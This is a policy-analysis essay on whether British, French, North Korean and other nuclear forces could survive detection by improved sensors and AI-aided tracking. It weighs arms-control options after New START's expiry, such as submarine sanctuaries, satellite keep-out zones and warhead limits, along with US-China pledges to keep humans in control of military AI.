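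Britain keeps one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at a time, so an enemy that found it would have found every British nuclear weapon at sea. The rest would be in port or at the warhead depot near the Faslane base in Scotland. Submarines have been Britain's only way to deliver nuclear weapons since it retired its last air-dropped bomb in the 1990s. An attacker would therefore need to sink one submarine and destroy a few fixed sites, whereas in the United States or China it would face hundreds of silos.

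France would have more left than Britain. Its nuclear-armed aircraft operate mainly from three air bases, and its carrier can also launch nuclear missiles. According to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, additional submarines can put to sea at short notice. If France learned during a crisis that an enemy had detected its submarine, it could recover some of its security. In a surprise attack, however, the aircraft and the other submarines would be at known bases, and France would be nearly as exposed as Britain.

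An enemy that found the submarine would still have to destroy it. Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter told the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026) that a submarine an enemy had located might no longer be there an hour later. But a government might not know that anyone was following its submarine. Missile submarines avoid transmitting on patrol, so the government might take time to learn that one had sunk, and longer to establish that the sinking was not an accident.

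Naval witnesses consider this a remote possibility. John Aitken, a retired commodore and former deputy director of submarines, told the same committee that the invulnerability of Britain's Vanguard-class boats was "absolutely unchallenged". Aitken had hunted them in exercises and found them "disappointingly quiet". His experience is better evidence than most outsiders can offer. However, he now works for the defence company Thales, and British exercises do not test what Russian sensors can do.

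The condition of the fleet is a more immediate problem. For now, a mechanical failure looks more likely than a Russian breakthrough to leave Britain without a submarine at sea. HMS *Vengeance* returned to Scotland in November 2026 after a record 217 days under water. Altman and Newdick (2026), in *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like*, describe a hull covered in algae and missing some of the tiles that help hide it from sonar. The patrol lasted at least a week longer than planned because the replacement boat had to return to base with a fault. According to NukewatchUK's *Royal Navy Vanguard class nuclear armed submarine movements* (2026), a second boat is in a long refit, and a submarine back from patrol usually needs months of repairs.

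Long patrols do have the advantage of fewer departures from port, when a submarine is easiest to detect. Extending patrols from 90 to 217 days cuts the departures required from about four a year to fewer than two.

Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times to make its deterrent less vulnerable. The UK Government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* argues that keeping the submarines in port until a crisis would cost about the same, expose them to a pre-emptive strike and make their departure look aggressive. It denies that anyone could hack the missiles but does not discuss whether the submarines could be detected. Willett reports in *UK considering second nuclear system to bolster European deterrence* that Britain has also considered adding a second kind of nuclear force. In June 2025 the government decided to buy twelve American F-35A aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission, but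 their bombs would belong to the United States, so they would not give Britain an independent reserve.

France made a larger change in 2026. In the March speech, Macron ordered more warheads and said France would stop publishing the total. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* calls this the first increase since 1992 and attributes it mainly to improving missile defences and the need to reassure allies. Extra warheads help surviving missiles get through those defences, but they don't protect a submarine that an enemy has found.

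Another part of the plan, which Macron called "forward deterrence", does address survivability. French nuclear-capable aircraft could disperse temporarily to allied countries. An attacker would have to watch many more airfields and might have to bomb several countries to disarm France. The benefit depends on whether the aircraft bring their nuclear missiles. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) reports that Paris does not envisage stationing nuclear weapons in these countries. France and Germany are also developing an early-warning system, which could give the aircraft time to take off.

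### What can make up for vulnerability?

An ally's weapons can compensate for the vulnerability of a state's own. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of finding the British submarine and an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the French one, it would have a 1 per cent chance of finding both. In July 2025 the two governments declared that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. An attacker might still doubt that France would risk Paris after Britain had lost its deterrent. The British government makes the same argument against relying on the United States, since an enemy would then only have to judge how far it could push Washington. No country has publicly promised to retaliate with nuclear weapons on behalf of Pakistan or North Korea, although North Korea has a defence treaty with Russia.

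A few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack if they can reach a city. If three North Korean missiles survive and the defences have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Few governments would accept that risk to settle an ordinary dispute, though some might if they thought North Korea was about to fire everything it had.

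Uncertainty about the size of an arsenal also helps protect it. If North Korea may have anywhere from 60 to 100 weapons, an attacker that had destroyed 60 would not know whether it had finished or had up to 40 left to find. Israel has gone furthest in this direction by never confirming that it has nuclear weapons. Outside experts think its submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles, which would be valuable to a country with so little land to hide launchers on.

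Better surveillance could reduce this protection by making an attacker confident in its count of the defender's weapons. If the count is too low, the defender cannot easily prove it without revealing where some of the uncounted weapons are.

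## What could arms control do?

Arms control treaties once let nuclear powers prove how many weapons they had without revealing where they would hide them in a war. Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, mobile launchers were based in areas of up to five square kilometres, where satellites and inspectors could count them. Crews could also move the launchers around a surrounding area of up to 125,000 square kilometres. One warhead of the kind in Li's study destroys any launcher within an area of about 26 square kilometres, so bombarding the whole surrounding area would have taken more than 4,700 warheads.

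A treaty that stopped countries from finding each other's launchers would be much harder to write.

### Why sensing and software are hard to limit

A radar satellite that can follow a missile launcher can also follow tanks, and governments use satellites to check that others are keeping to treaties. A ban on such satellites would therefore weaken a state's conventional forces and make other agreements harder to verify.

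A treaty could instead limit the number of satellites, so that they pass overhead often enough to count launchers in garrison but too rarely to follow them on the road. In the earlier example, cutting the revisit time from 24 minutes to six reduced the length of road an attacker had to search from 310 kilometres to 19. Telescopes and ground radars can count satellites in orbit, but they cannot easily show what a satellite's radar does, because ordinary imaging satellites can sometimes detect moving vehicles too. A state could also buy extra images from private companies.

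Software is especially hard to limit. Inspectors might examine a targeting program on one computer while a second copy ran elsewhere, and an update could turn a permitted program into a forbidden one overnight. Large hardware that is slow to build is easier to limit. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted where each side could build early-warning radars, and in 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet one near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow it. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar.

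The country with the best sensors has the least reason to negotiate. If only one navy can trail the other's submarines, only that navy would lose an advantage under a ban on trailing. The weaker side would have to offer something else in return, such as a limit on new silos.

### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in over half a century (Croucher 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

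When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, blames Washington for the treaty's end. But he concedes, as reported in *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), that the United States has not yet spoken of directly increasing its warheads. It has confirmed it is ready to use its stored capacity and to convert some aircraft back to nuclear missions. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, also faults the Trump administration, writing in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) that it has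 failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a declaration, published in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they announced no arms control talks, and that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

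### What Washington and Beijing agreed about AI

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American and Chinese accounts of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, which are nearly identical on AI. Both governments said they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and had agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese list in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

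The November talks produced a more specific claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview that covers only the launch of "major" military operations. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The three-way declaration does not mention AI.

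Even a precise version of this promise would do little for survivability. AI threatens hidden weapons by helping to find and track them, which happens before anyone gives an order. A president could keep the promise and still order a disarming strike using a target list compiled by software. The promise is more useful against automated retaliation, as is the 2024 understanding between Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

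Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or means of enforcement. He proposes regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that stop software from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Auditors could watch a drill and read the procedures, but they could not be sure that the same software would run in a war. A nuclear power is also unlikely to show outsiders the code.

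### Submarine sanctuaries and limits on trailing

A sanctuary is a sea area where one side's missile submarines patrol and the other side's anti-submarine forces may not enter. Its main benefit would be to stop those forces from trailing the submarines in peacetime. An attacker that had to start searching the area after a war began would probably need months to find the submarines, whereas one already following every submarine could strike at once.

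The Soviet Union proposed submarine sanctuaries several times. In March 1982 Leonid Brezhnev suggested confining both sides' missile submarines to agreed areas, and Soviet negotiators later asked for zones free of anti-submarine forces. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed ending anti-submarine activity in parts of the Pacific. The United States refused. It was far better at hunting submarines, and its 1986 Maritime Strategy called for attacking Soviet submarines in their bastions. Its own missile submarines were safe in the open ocean and did not need a sanctuary. A sanctuary would also have freed the Soviet ships and aircraft that guarded the bastions to fight elsewhere, and it conflicted with the American insistence on free navigation.

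The same objections apply today, because guarding bastions still ties up Russian and Chinese forces. American strategy documents no longer call openly for threatening missile submarines, but Stefanick quotes a 2020 article reporting that the US Navy was considering how to "deny the bastions" to Russia.

Compliance with a sanctuary would be hard to check. If the defender has a one in ten chance of detecting each intruding submarine, it has a 65 per cent chance of detecting at least one of ten intrusions. But to prove the violation, it might have to publish its sonar recordings, which would show the intruder how well the defender's sensors work. In *Off the Beach* (Hayes, 2018), Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, cites verification and enforcement as reasons why sanctuaries are even less practical now than when governments first discussed them.

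Hayes suggests limiting each country to one or two missile submarines, with one at sea. That would reduce the threat each fleet poses, but an attacker would have to trail only one submarine.

Hayes also proposes that every submarine and underwater drone give notice before passing through an international strait. Coastal states would track any that did not. The rule would expose attack submarines and drones on their way to hunt missile submarines, but it would also give an attacker its first detection of a missile submarine. Exempting missile submarines would not help much, because a listening post would have to identify each one to know that it was exempt.

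A ban on trailing by drones might be easier to reach, because few navies depend on them for this yet. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries could share information about autonomous systems under an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft that met at sea. But a drone trailing a submarine works only if nobody notices it, so violations would be as hard to catch as those by crewed submarines.

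### Keep-out zones around satellites

Many early-warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, where an enemy satellite could approach slowly and wait nearby. A keep-out zone would ban unannounced approaches. If a hostile satellite closes in at 10 metres per second, a zone with a radius of 100 kilometres gives nearly three hours' warning, compared with 100 seconds if the satellite is already waiting one kilometre away.

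The proposed zone would be the easiest of these measures to check, because several countries can track objects in high orbit. It would help states that rely on launch on warning, and might make them less nervous when a satellite malfunctions. But it would not stop an attacker from using lasers, jammers, cyber attacks or missiles from the ground.

The zones would not work for satellites in low orbit, which can pass each other at 15 kilometres a second, fast enough to cover 100 kilometres in under seven seconds. That may be fortunate, because most of the satellites that could track mobile launchers are in low orbit, and a rule protecting them would shield the attacker's sensors from the defender.

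### Promises not to attack command systems

Nuclear powers could promise not to attack each other's nuclear command systems, whether by cyberattack or other means. India and Pakistan signed a related agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these installations every January. The lists cover reactors and similar sites, not military headquarters. Listing secret command posts would show the other side where to attack.

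Nobody could verify compliance with a ban on cyber attacks before one occurred, because reading messages on a network requires much the same access as blocking them, and no major power will give up spying. Another difficulty is entanglement, where the same satellite or headquarters directs both nuclear and conventional forces. A state may want to destroy it to weaken the conventional forces.

Such a promise could still affect what a government does. It would give military lawyers and planners a written reason to object to an attack, and a president might have to approve any exception. The promise would matter most in a conventional war that leaders were trying to keep limited, but an attacker launching a deliberate disarming strike would ignore it.

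### Limits on interceptors and warheads

The ABM Treaty allowed each side 200 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol cut this to 100. The United States withdrew in 2002. A new limit on interceptors would address what seems to have driven much of China's build-up. Satellites could count interceptors on the ground, but space-based interceptors would require inspections before launch because they can look like any other satellite.

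North Korea is the greatest obstacle to a limit on orbital interceptors. Lair and colleagues estimate that a limit of 200 would leave China's deterrent almost untouched, but that stopping four fast-burning North Korean missiles would take more than 5,600. No single limit would both reassure China and allow the United States the orbital defence it might want against North Korea.

Limits on warheads can directly reduce counterforce capability. Hayes proposes one warhead on each submarine-launched missile. Fourteen American submarines with 20 missiles each would carry 280 warheads, and the 400 silo missiles would carry another 400. These 680 warheads would be too few to aim two at each of China's 350 silos, but one surviving submarine could still destroy 20 cities. New START inspectors checked the number of warheads on selected missiles, so governments know how to verify such a limit.

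But a country could put stored warheads back on its missiles after leaving the treaty. American planners who want to be able to target both Russian and Chinese forces would also oppose it. More generally, Hayes points out that most nuclear states have more than one potential enemy. A limit that seems fair between two states may leave one too weak against a third.

### Notice of dispersals and exercises

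Advance notice could keep a government from mistaking a dispersal or an exercise for preparations to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and in 1989 to announce one major strategic bomber exercise a year. Satellites can confirm that the activity matches the announcement.

Advance notice of launcher movements works well for exercises but badly for a real dispersal. A country that announced on Monday that its launchers would leave on Tuesday would give its opponent a day to attack them in garrison. It could instead send the message as the launchers left and omit their destinations, but the opponent might not believe it, since a government preparing to attack would send the same message. The crisis memorandum that the American and Chinese militaries are working on could at least specify who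 would receive such a message.

### Unilateral restraint

A government can also limit its nuclear forces without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps within days. Neither waited for a verification agreement. These steps were quick, but relations were already improving, and either side could have reversed much of what it did.

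Stefanick quotes David Logan's advice that the United States consider limiting anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines in a war, to reduce the risk of nuclear escalation. China could not easily tell whether the US Navy was following that advice, because such restraint is harder to see than bombers on a runway. Following it might also make it harder for the Navy to fight Chinese attack submarines, which operate in the same waters and which sonar may not distinguish from missile submarines.

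### Is counterforce worth keeping?

Supporters of counterforce object to most of these proposals because the proposals would remove a way to save lives if deterrence failed. They also argue that allies such as Japan and South Korea will have more trust in an American promise to defend them if the United States can reduce the damage it would suffer in doing so.

Whether this is right depends on how much damage counterforce prevents and how much it raises the risk of war. If it would cut the losses in a nuclear war from 50 cities to 25, it reduces the expected loss as long as it less than doubles the chance of war. If it would cut them only to 45, it reduces the expected loss only if it raises that chance by less than about 11%.

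Against Russia, which has a large arsenal, secure submarines and launch on warning, the second case is probably closer to the truth, and the argument for restraint is strong. Against North Korea, counterforce might prevent most of the damage. China is in between, and is becoming more like Russia as its early warning improves. Allies would also gain from restraint if it made escalation less likely, since their cities and bases are nearest to the fighting.

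The United States might therefore want to accept limits with Russia and China but keep its options against North Korea. Limits on warheads and trailing could allow this, but limits on satellites could not, because a satellite that passes over North Korea also passes over China.

### What a state can do alone

Ellsberg's 1960 test is still useful. Under it, a state should prefer measures that protect its own weapons without improving its first-strike capability. The table applies the test to five measures a state can take without an agreement.

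| Measure | What it protects against | Effect on the state's own first strike |
|---|---|---|
| More tunnels, shelters and decoys for launchers | Tracking by satellites and drones | Little or none |
| Sensors around its own submarine bases | Trailing from port | Little, if they stay near home |
| One warhead on each silo missile | An attack that destroys many warheads with few | Weakens it |
| Several different routes for launch orders | Cyber attack and jamming | Little |
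| Two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack | False alarms | None |

These measures can also benefit the rival. Horowitz argues that a state that trusts its second strike has less need for risky AI in its nuclear forces. Such a state can also more easily follow Kimball's advice to move away from prompt retaliation.

Even defensive measures can cause friction. Chinese sensors that protect missile submarines near Hainan would also detect American attack submarines coming to defend Taiwan. Decoys make an arsenal harder to count, which could undermine a future limit on launchers. A state could make counting easier by following START I's example, leaving its real launchers where others can count them in peacetime and bringing out the decoys only when it disperses the launchers.
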